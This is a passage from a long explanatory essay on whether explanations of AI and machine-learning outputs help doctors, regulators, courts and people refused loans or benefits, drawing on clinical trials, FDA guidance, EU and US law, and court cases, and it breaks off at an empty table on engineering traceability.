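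A Lean check shows that a statement follows from the rules of mathematics, so someone still has to make sure that the statement says what the mathematicians meant. It also does not show that the proof in the accompanying paper is correct, because the Lean code may contain a different proof. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with a fact about matrices, which are square tables of numbers. If a matrix A is symmetric, the diagonal entries of A² never add up to less than zero. For example, take

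A = (1, 2; 2, 1)

where the semicolon separates the rows. The written proof rotates the axes until only the diagonal numbers 3 and −1 remain, then adds their squares: 9 + 1 = 10. ChatGPT's Lean version leaves the matrix as it is and adds the squares of all four entries: 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Both proofs are correct, but Lean has checked only the second. A reader who learned the first would have a good justification for the result and a wrong idea of what the computer had verified.

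The same thing happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One step in the paper limits the size of a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's proof, not that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

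Even a perfect match would not make a proof understandable. A Lean proof consists entirely of explicit steps. Hindustan Times describes recent papers from AI companies as almost impenetrable to human minds. Melissa Lee, a professor at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on a favourite problem. The manuscripts vary, and one mathematician praised the ones he had looked at for citing other people's work better. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a letter warning that the race to solve problems threatens the purpose of the subject.

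Mathematicians want to understand a proof partly because its methods may solve other problems. Someone who only needs the theorem can rely on the Lean check, much as London's patient can rely on aspirin. OpenAI seems to accept that people still need to understand the proofs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company will fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results.

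Doctors have no tool that can check a model's output the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. A checked theorem holds in every case it covers, but a model that is right for 92 patients in 100 is wrong for the other eight, and a doctor can't tell from the accuracy figure which patients those are. When she asks for the model's reasons, she is partly trying to identify the patients it gets wrong.

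## What do doctors need from an explanation, and does getting one help?

Doctors who already work with alarms and risk scores can say fairly precisely what they want to know about a model's result. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten of them at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They asked the intensive care doctors to imagine that a model had warned of an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they hadn't been worried about, and the emergency doctors to imagine that a model had ranked a patient who looked well as high risk.

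All ten wanted to know which clinical facts the model's result was based on. They planned to compare these facts with their own judgment and use them to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They also wanted to know when the model was likely to fail, for example because it had no access to part of a patient's history. They didn't expect perfect predictions, and would accept a less accurate model if they could see why it fell short. Their continued use of the model would depend most on whether it kept being right about their own patients.

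Intensive care doctors also wanted to see what had changed. A blood pressure of 95 has a different meaning in a patient who was at 130 an hour ago than in one who has been at 95 all week, so a list of current values can leave out important information.

The doctors had little time for explanations. Some liked the idea of seeing similar past patients when making a diagnosis, but not in intensive care or an emergency. One senior doctor wanted to know the model's equation and its weights, but added that too much detail would not help. To be useful, an explanation also has to affect what the doctor does next. If she would treat patients of any age the same way, learning that age raised the risk doesn't help her, even if the model relies heavily on age.

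How much doctors care about the reasons for a model's output depends partly on what they use the model for. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted a model to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to point out suspicious areas that they would examine themselves. One pathologist in the second group said that it "doesn't have to be very accurate".

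A more recent worry is that a model can be wrong without sounding unsure. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants raised this. A consultant surgeon said they can usually detect a junior doctor's mistake from a gap in the history, a missed examination or uncertainty in the doctor's voice. A confident answer from a model offers no such clues, and a junior doctor may not feel able to question it.

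Both studies are small. Tonekaboni and colleagues chose people who already knew about machine learning and asked them about hypothetical tools. Doctors may also ask for things that don't improve their decisions.

### Asthma and surgical ink

A model can make accurate predictions for a reason that would harm patients if a hospital acted on it. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* describes a well-known case in which a model learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent the patients with asthma to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their risk below that of a typical patient.

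As an invented example, suppose that 15% of patients with asthma would die with ordinary care, but intensive care reduces this to 6%, while 10% of other patients die. Because the records show fewer deaths among patients with asthma, the model predicts a lower risk for them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would send home people whose risk without intensive care is at least 15%. Testing the model on more records would not reveal the problem, because the patients with asthma in those records had intensive care too.

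Rich Caruana and colleagues described the case in 2015. A readable set of rules learned from the same data included the rule that asthma lowered the risk, and doctors could see that nobody should act on it. The researchers also had a more accurate neural network, but decided against using it because it had presumably learned the same pattern and might contain others that nobody had noticed. Doctors could recognize the problem in the rules because asthma is a named condition that they already knew was dangerous. But the rules didn't include the reason for the pattern, and someone had to work that out from knowing how hospitals treat these patients.

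The melanoma detector that Kambhampati criticised in Communications of the ACM went wrong in a different way: surgeons' ink could mislead it. Surgeons often draw on the skin around suspicious moles, so training pictures can contain more ink next to melanomas than next to harmless moles. A network can then do well on similar pictures by treating ink as a sign of cancer. Julia Winkler and colleagues found this fault in 2019, without needing an explanation of the network, by testing the detector on the same harmless moles with and without ink. Nobody could run the equivalent test for asthma, because it would mean withholding intensive care from people who need it.

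A saliency map could have shown that the network was using the ink if it had marked only the ink. But Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, point out that the marked area may contain both ink and a genuine sign of melanoma. The dermatologist then can't tell which one the network used. If she finds a genuine sign there, she will probably assume the network used it too, a form of confirmation bias.

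Such faults are easier to spot when a model's inputs have names. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that used hundreds of unselected items from patients' records. Closer inspection showed that it treated a visit from a priest as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. It is easy to see why this sign works, and that it could become unreliable if the hospital changed its visiting arrangements, even if its patients were just as ill.

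### Trials with marked images

Trials of explanations measure accuracy (how often the doctor's diagnosis is right), confidence (how sure she is of it) and trust (how willing she is to rely on the model). An explanation can raise confidence and trust without improving accuracy. This is harmful when the model is wrong, because the doctor is less likely to question it.

The best-known trial tested whether explanations protect doctors from a faulty model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each a cause. According to The Hospitalist, the trial took place in 13 US states and included doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The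 trial randomly assigned 226 people to see the model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. The explanations were saliency maps of the patients' chest X-rays.

Each person judged nine cases, including two without a model's help as a baseline. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises the results. Accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when people saw a standard model's predictions and explanations. It was 11.3 points below when they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce this drop. The 4.4-point gain reflects the predictions and explanations together, so it doesn't show that the explanations helped.

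University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations did contain a warning, because they highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density in patients over 80. Low bone density is a sign of age and does not cause respiratory failure. But to notice the problem, a clinician looking at a marked patch of X-ray had to realise both that the model was responding to the bone and that bone was a poor basis for the diagnosis. A written explanation such as "the model is using signs of old age" would have been much harder to miss, although nobody has tested whether it would have helped.

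Other good evidence is scarce. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with a model's predictions, and finally with both predictions and saliency maps. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the maps added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the maps came last, practice would have favoured them, so the order probably doesn't explain why the gain was so small.

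In another of the eight, 97 clinicians rated saliency maps highly for trust and ease of understanding. This was only a survey, and the neurosurgeons' results show why such ratings can't replace measuring accuracy.

### Explanations in dermatologists' words

Doctors may get more from an explanation that names what the model found. Chanda and colleagues built a system that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles, explains each diagnosis in the terms dermatologists use, and shows where each feature appears in the image. Dermatologists worked first without help, then with the system's diagnoses, and then with its explanations too. The explanations made the dermatologists more confident and more willing to trust the system, but did not make them significantly more accurate than the diagnoses alone did.

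A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find an improvement in accuracy. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas a dermatologist recognises and the share of harmless moles they correctly clear, so that no one could score well by calling nearly everything harmless. The 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with the system's diagnoses alone and 82.7% when they also saw its explanations.

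A gain of 2.8 points is worth having in cancer diagnosis, but not every dermatologist improved. With explanations, 34 did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Together, the two studies suggest that explanations in medical terms can help a little, and that they affect confidence and trust more easily than accuracy.

Ideally, an explanation would make a doctor more confident when the model is right and less confident when it is wrong. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* found a hint of this among people diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. After a correct prediction, average confidence rose by 0.296 without an explanation and by 0.409 with one. After an incorrect prediction, it fell by 0.056 without an explanation and by 0.154 with one. But the standard errors were large, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

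### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain a diagnosis in ordinary medical prose, so doctors don't have to interpret a marked patch. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan, typing the answer instead of picking from a list. One group worked alone, and the others saw advice from GPT-4, released in 2023, in one of three formats.

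| Format of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses they adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with short reasons | 65% for the top one | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

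The last column covers cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong. For the list of five, it shows how often radiologists adopted the top diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them to spot and correct the model's mistakes. The last column supports this only in comparison with the list of five. Radiologists adopted about 30% of the wrong diagnoses whether they saw detailed reasoning or hardly any. (Some of them might have made the same mistakes without help.)

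The reasoning also came with better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it right on 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15, and one extra correct case can raise the accuracy of a radiologist who follows the advice by up to five percentage points. Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of seeing the reasoning from the effect of getting better advice. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, step-by-step reasoning still outperformed the other formats. When they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, though they note that this leaves out cases where the advice made more of a difference.

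When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis, radiologists accepted it 94.0% of the time if its reasoning was faulty and 90.8% of the time if its reasoning was sound. Faulty reasoning should have made them more hesitant if they were checking it. They most likely could tell whether the diagnosis looked right and paid less attention to the steps. They also rated the three formats as about equally helpful, so their impressions would not have revealed which worked best.

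The trial's results on the form of explanations are still encouraging. A list of five diagnoses, which resembles what doctors produce themselves, led radiologists to accept far more wrong answers. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list seems to cover every possibility, and so discourages people from thinking of a sixth diagnosis.

Fluent explanations also contain medical mistakes. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed 20 cases in which a language model recommended a form of breathing support and explained why. The recommendations followed the published guidelines in 95% of cases, but the physicians agreed with them in only 65%. They found clinically significant errors in three explanations and important omissions in six. A recommendation can match the guideline and still be wrong for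 the patient, which is one reason the doctors in Toronto wanted to know what a model had not taken into account.

### Do explanations of single cases give false assurance?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current methods can't give doctors reliable explanations of individual decisions and may falsely reassure them. A doctor who sees a marked patch of lung may assume the model found whatever she would have looked for there. The researchers recommended testing models thoroughly on data from the developers' own hospitals and from elsewhere, and warned against requiring explanations. They thought explanations were more useful for checking a model's overall behaviour.

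The trial by Jabbour and colleagues, published two years later, strongly supports this. The explanations showed clinicians that the model was relying on the wrong information, but most of the damage remained. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring's defence of post-hoc explanations as justifications doesn't help much here, because a plausible justification could persuade a doctor to accept a wrong answer.

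Chanda and colleagues reply that testing is important but doesn't give doctors a way to judge a particular diagnosis. Their solution is to name the feature as well as show where it is. The follow-up study gives this some support, though a wrong name gives doctors false reassurance.

The asthma case supports a different reply. Thorough testing would not have caught the fault if the test hospitals had also sent patients with asthma to intensive care, as good hospitals would. Someone had to see what the model had learned and know enough medicine to object. But the researchers found the problem by reading general rules before anyone used the model on patients. Unlike a doctor answering an alarm, they had time and were looking for faults, as were the researchers who invented the three-bathroom apartment. Ghassemi and colleagues' objection is therefore convincing for maps of single cases but much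 weaker for readable descriptions of a whole model.

### Software that doctors can check for themselves

American law gives developers a reason to explain their software's advice. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals has not counted as a medical device, so it avoids the regulation that applies to devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version, which the FDA (2026) issued on 29 January, is not legally binding, but it shows what the agency will expect. To be exempt, software has to meet all four of these conditions:

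- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace her judgment.
- It enables her to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

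For the last condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of which inputs the software needs, how its developers built and tested it, and what data they used. For each patient, the software should also show relevant details and flag anything missing or unexpected. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. That excludes the cardiac arrest alarm that the Toronto doctors imagined, even with a good explanation.

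The FDA gives an example of a learned model that fails. The software reads a patient's record, including the report on her latest mammogram, and suggests what to do next. Although its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and published a summary of its performance, it is still a device because the doctor can't see exactly which information it uses, whether the development and test data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A program for kidney failure passes if it names the guideline it applies, shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, and lists what is missing from the patient's record.

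The guidance does not exclude learned models as such, since it lists machine learning among the methods a developer might describe. The FDA does not ask for a model's weights in it. The invented pneumonia network uses six ordinary measurements, so its developer could perhaps get the exemption by documenting the data and tests and showing which measurements raised a patient's risk most. That would depend largely on whether the FDA considered hospital admission an urgent decision. The agency would let software estimate a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but not the risk over the next 24 hours.

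A network that reads chest X-rays or pictures of moles can't get the exemption, even with an excellent explanation, because it analyses medical images. It isn't banned, but its developer has to follow the FDA's rules for devices, under which the agency can assess safety and effectiveness. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) advises developers that the more of a black box their software is to health professionals, the greater the risk that the FDA will call it a device. A developer may therefore be able to choose between giving doctors enough information to check the advice and giving the regulator evidence that the software works.

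The exemption assumes that professionals who can review the basis for a recommendation will use their own judgment. The FDA itself warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from another law firm, says the agency's only evidence is a 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. There is now better evidence from medicine. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning adopted nearly a third of its wrong diagnoses, even though they had no time limit.

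The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the basis for the software's advice. Such a test would be most informative if it included cases where the software is wrong and measured how many of those errors doctors caught.

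## What reasons does the law demand, and can a learned model supply them?

People who are refused a benefit or a loan can't ignore the decision the way a doctor can ignore a model's advice she distrusts. The law therefore gives them ways to challenge the refusal, and most of these start from the reasons for it.

Suppose an office refuses Bench-Capon's invented hospital-visiting benefit because the claimant has £3,400 in capital, £400 over the limit. She can dispute the fact by showing that £600 of the money belongs to her sister, or dispute the rule by arguing that savings for a funeral don't count as capital. An appeal tribunal can check either point without repeating the whole assessment. If a neighbour with £3,400 received the benefit, she can ask how his case differed. She could do none of this if the office told her only that a system had scored her claim at 0.31.

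Reasons of this kind justify the decision. The office may refuse a claim only if the claimant fails one of the six conditions, so the tribunal wants to know whether she failed one, not what first made the official suspicious. A private lender has more freedom, because no statute lists the acceptable grounds for refusing a loan. The lender mainly has to avoid forbidden grounds, such as sex or ethnic origin.

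A review for bias also needs the true cause of a decision. An office might refuse foreign claimants who have £3,400 but overlook the same excess in everyone else. Every refusal letter would give a correct legal ground, although nationality determined who was refused. American courts call a stated reason that hides the real one a pretext. A learned model can produce the same mismatch without anyone intending it. For example, networks trained on this benefit scored 99% while ignoring two of its conditions.

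### A phone contract for €10 a month

The best-known duty to explain automated decisions is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own safeguards.

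Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, part of its non-binding introduction. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, answered the question in a dispute over a cheap phone contract.

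In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, so a court in Vienna suspected that the information she had received did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

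The agency itself had not refused the contract. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU had held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if another firm draws strongly on the score.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data used, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer.

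The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" and be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse a firm from explaining it.

By this standard, the 81 numbers of the invented pneumonia network would not count as an explanation, even though they leave nothing out. The Court wants a faithful account that an ordinary person can follow. A firm with a short scorecard can provide one, but a firm whose network has no short description would have to simplify, and the Court didn't say how much a firm may leave out. If judges read "actually applied" strictly, some firms may have to use simpler models for these decisions.

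The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must let CK check that it is true. The CJEU confirmed that she can check the personal data, and said the agency had to explain any difference between the real result and the one it sent her. But it did not require the agency to give her everything she would need to test the explanation herself, so she may need a court or a data protection authority to test it for her.

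The CJEU also ruled out blanket exclusions like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. This procedure works well against secrecy but helps little when the model itself is hard to understand.

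### How to get a loan at €35,000

For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain a decision without describing the model's internal workings.

Suppose a lender uses the following formula, with income and debt in thousands of euros, and lends to anyone who scores at least 60:

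score = 2 × yearly income − 3 × debt + 4 × years at current address

An applicant earns €30,000, owes €6,000 and has lived at her address for two years. Her score is 60 − 18 + 8 = 50, so the lender refuses her. If she earned €35,000, her score would be 70 − 18 + 8 = 60 and she would get the loan.

The lender can therefore tell her, "You earn €30,000. At €35,000 we would have lent you the money." This explanation is true, and she can use it without knowing the formula. She can point out the mistake if she actually earns €36,000, and otherwise she knows what income to aim for. A lender with a much larger model could give her the same kind of explanation by trying different inputs and seeing when the decision changed.

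To find a counterfactual for a complex model, Wachter and colleagues search for altered data x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, y is the output the applicant needs, and d is the distance between the altered data and her real data, x. The search raises the number λ until the output is close enough to y. The answer depends on how the distance is calculated, because a year at an address and €1,000 of income have no common unit. One solution is to divide each change by the amount that item typically varies among applicants. Suppose these amounts are €12,000 for income, €4,000 for debt and five years for time at an address:

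| Change that brings the score to 60 | Size of change | Divided by typical variation |
|---|---|---|
| Income from €30,000 to €35,000 | 5 | 0.42 |
| Debt from €6,000 to about €2,670 | 3.33 | 0.83 |
| Time at address from 2 to 4.5 years | 2.5 | 0.50 |

If a year counts the same as €1,000, the smallest change is 2.5 more years at the address. If each change is instead divided by how much that factor typically varies, the smallest change is the extra income. A combination of changes would also work. With an income of €32,000 and a debt of €4,000, she would score 64 − 12 + 8 = 60. All of these counterfactuals are true, so the lender can choose which to mention.

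She also can't rely on the advice if other facts change. If she earns €35,000 by taking a job in another city, her time at her address falls to zero and she scores 70 − 18 + 0 = 52. The lender may also change the formula before she applies again.

A more serious problem is that a counterfactual doesn't show whether the rule is lawful. Suppose the lender had set the pass mark at 50 for men and 60 for women. A man with the same income, debt and address as the woman who was refused would get the loan. The lender could still truthfully tell her that €35,000 would have been enough, and it would give the same explanation if everyone needed 60.

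Changing her sex in the data would expose this rule, but a lender has little reason to volunteer that counterfactual. The same kind of test would miss a rule that disadvantages a group indirectly. If a formula awards points for time at an address, and members of an ethnic minority have lived at theirs for an average of two years while other applicants average seven, the minority applicants start 20 points behind on average. Changing an applicant's ethnic origin would not affect the score, because the formula doesn't include it. Someone would have to compare results across groups and then ask whether the lender can justify the rule. Under EU law, it must be an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

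Counterfactual explanations also require inputs that people can name. For an image classifier, the smallest change that alters the output is often an adversarial perturbation, which people can't see.

### What American lenders have to tell applicants

Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender has to state the main specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't just say that her score was too low. If it uses a scoring system, the reasons have to be factors that the system scored.

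The notice can be brief. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender can give a reason such as "length of residence" without saying how or why it counted against her.

The commentary also accepts more than one way of choosing the main reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each item with the average for people who reached or only just exceeded the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. Here is the same applicant with dollars instead of euros and some invented averages:

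| Item | Her points | People who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 64 | 76 |
| Debt | −18 | −24 | −24 |
| Time at address | 8 | 20 | 16 |

The applicant loses the most points on her address (12) when compared with people who barely passed, but on her income (16) when compared with all applicants. The lender could list both reasons, but their order would depend on the comparison it chose.

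Even a formula that adds up points can therefore produce more than one acceptable answer. In a network, the effect of income depends on the other inputs, so there are no separate points to compare. The lender could use a post-hoc method such as SHAP, but the reasons would also depend on the choice of method.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that oversees lenders, told them that they must give specific, accurate reasons even if their algorithm is too complex for them to identify any. In effect, they could not use such an algorithm to refuse credit. The agency also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation.

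In Circular 2023-03, the agency added that lenders can't simply tick the closest reason on its sample form. For example, if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of particular purchases, giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents (CFPB, 2025; CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The Act and Regulation B still bind lenders, because the circulars only interpreted them. A lender that can't identify its reasons still risks breaking the law, but applicants can no longer cite current CFPB guidance on this point. In the EU, the CJEU had made a similar point about complexity in a binding ruling less than three months before the withdrawal.

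### Has the AI Act's right to an explanation started?

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, which leaves a large gap. If a benefits official reads a model's risk score, considers it and refuses a claim, Article 22 may not cover the claimant. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final choice.

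The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the administration of justice among the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act. Article 86 covers every use in that annex except critical infrastructure. If a decision involving one of these systems significantly affects a person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her this right, as the GDPR sometimes does.

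An office might reply that the system flagged her claim as high risk and that an official then refused it because she had not declared some savings. This reply describes the system's role and justifies the decision. Article 86 doesn't specify whether the office must also explain why the system flagged her claim, which she would need to know to find out whether the system was biased.

It is also unclear whether people can use the right in Article 86 yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the AI Act, including the rules on high-risk systems in Annex III, which now apply from 2 December 2027. But the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change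 to Article 86. Under the amended *Article 113*, provisions without a special date apply from 2 August 2026, so the right has formally taken effect.

An organisation could still argue that it owes nobody an explanation, because Article 86 depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and European Union lawmakers have postponed the rules for that classification. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system is already in use before the postponed rules take effect, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

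This second argument is strong, because every system that makes a decision in 2026 is in use before December 2027. A court may have to decide whether Article 86 is an exception. Until then, people would be unwise to depend on the right, even though it is written into the law.

### Two secret models in court

Courts have disagreed about how much they need to know about a model. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin reviewed Eric Loomis's six-year prison sentence. The judge who sentenced him had seen a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk on all its scales, but its developer kept the weights secret.

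Loomis argued that he couldn't check the accuracy of his score without knowing how COMPAS had calculated it. He also objected to the use of gender in the calculation. The court upheld the sentence, pointing out that he could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score. The sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence and said it would have been the same without COMPAS.

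The court did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must give other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports with a COMPAS score must also warn judges that the weights are secret, that the score is based on data about groups, and that studies have raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders.

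The court therefore accepted a justification that didn't depend on the model. This is reasonable if the judge would have passed the same sentence without the score, but a judge can't easily tell how much a score has influenced her. The court also rejected Loomis's complaint about gender because he had not shown that the judge relied on it. Whether she did is a causal question, which is much harder to answer when the weights are secret.

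A Dutch court demanded more in a 2020 case about SyRI, a government system that combined data from several agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The system produced risk reports on people it flagged as worth investigating. The government didn't tell those people about the reports. It also kept the risk model and its indicators secret, partly because it feared that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection.

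The District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted fighting fraud as a legitimate aim, but found that the law lacked adequate safeguards and that the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. The government denied that SyRI used methods such as deep learning, but the court said it couldn't verify this without seeing the model. It also worried that SyRI could discriminate against poorer people and immigrants, since the authorities had used it in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Without the indicators, nobody could check whether the government had dealt with the risk of discrimination.

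The two courts faced different questions. In Wisconsin, the judge could support one man's sentence with other reasons. The court in The Hague had to decide whether a law that let the government search many people's data contained enough protection, and a good reason for investigating one person would not have settled that.

Both cases were mainly about secrecy, so they leave open what happens if a government discloses everything and the model is a large network. Disclosure would let experts test the network for bias by comparing its results for different groups, but it would not give a person under investigation a reason she could understand or dispute.

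### Can a language model write the reasons afterwards?

Suppose a council uses a neural network to decide who gets a hardship grant. A language model then receives each application and the network's decision, and writes a letter giving reasons for the decision. The letters cite the right rules and facts, but the reasons in them played no part in the decisions.

One defence is that judges sometimes do the same. In 1929, the American federal judge Joseph Hutcheson wrote that he often decided on a hunch and then looked for legal reasons to support the decision. An appeal court reviews a judge's stated reasons without investigating how she thought of them, and the council's letters would likewise give applicants and tribunals stated reasons to examine. This defence works well when the law allows only one answer. A claimant with £3,400 in capital is over the limit, whatever the network responded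 to, and she can check the figure in the letter.

It works less well when officials have discretion. Imagine 200 applications, 100 from each of two districts, that could defensibly be granted or refused. The network approves 70 from one district and 40 from the other. The language model then writes 90 sound refusal letters. A tribunal could read any of them without finding a mistake, even if the application was refused because of the applicant's district.

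Published reasons also put pressure on a judge to decide later similar cases in the same way. The council's letters have no such effect on the network, which will make its next decision with the same weights. An applicant who corrects the problem mentioned in her letter may therefore get a second refusal with a new reason.

Whether the letters are enough depends on which law applies. They would fail the GDPR standard, because the CJEU requires an account of the procedure and principles "actually applied". An American lender could not use such a letter if it cited factors that the lender's system had not scored. Article 86 of the AI Act would require the council to disclose at least the network's role and the main elements of the decision.

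It is less clear whether a learned model can supply the reasons that officials have a general duty to give. If an official reads the application, agrees with the draft letter and would refuse the grant on those grounds alone, the reasons become hers, much as the other factors in the Loomis case were the judge's. But an official may simply sign a persuasive draft. Radiologists often accepted GPT-4's wrong diagnoses even when they could see its reasoning, and an official with hundreds of files may check even less. The FDA's exemption for software that doctors can check has the same weakness, because doctors may not check it.

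A council can avoid the problem for rules with precise conditions. The language model could find the capital figure in the application and show the official where it appears. Once she had confirmed it, an ordinary program could compare it with the £3,000 limit. The capital figure would then both cause the refusal and justify it. For a condition such as "exceptional hardship", nobody has written a test precise enough for a program to apply, so an official would still have to decide and give her own reasons.

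## What do engineers have to trace before they accept a learned component?

A program that compares a claimant's capital with a £3,000 limit is easy to check because one line of code carries out one rule. In aviation and other fields where a fault can kill people, engineers try to keep this link between rule and code throughout a system. They call it traceability, meaning that they can follow each requirement through the design to the code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement.

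Here are two invented components, one written by hand and one learned:

| Step | Pump cut-off | Runway detector |
|---|---|---|
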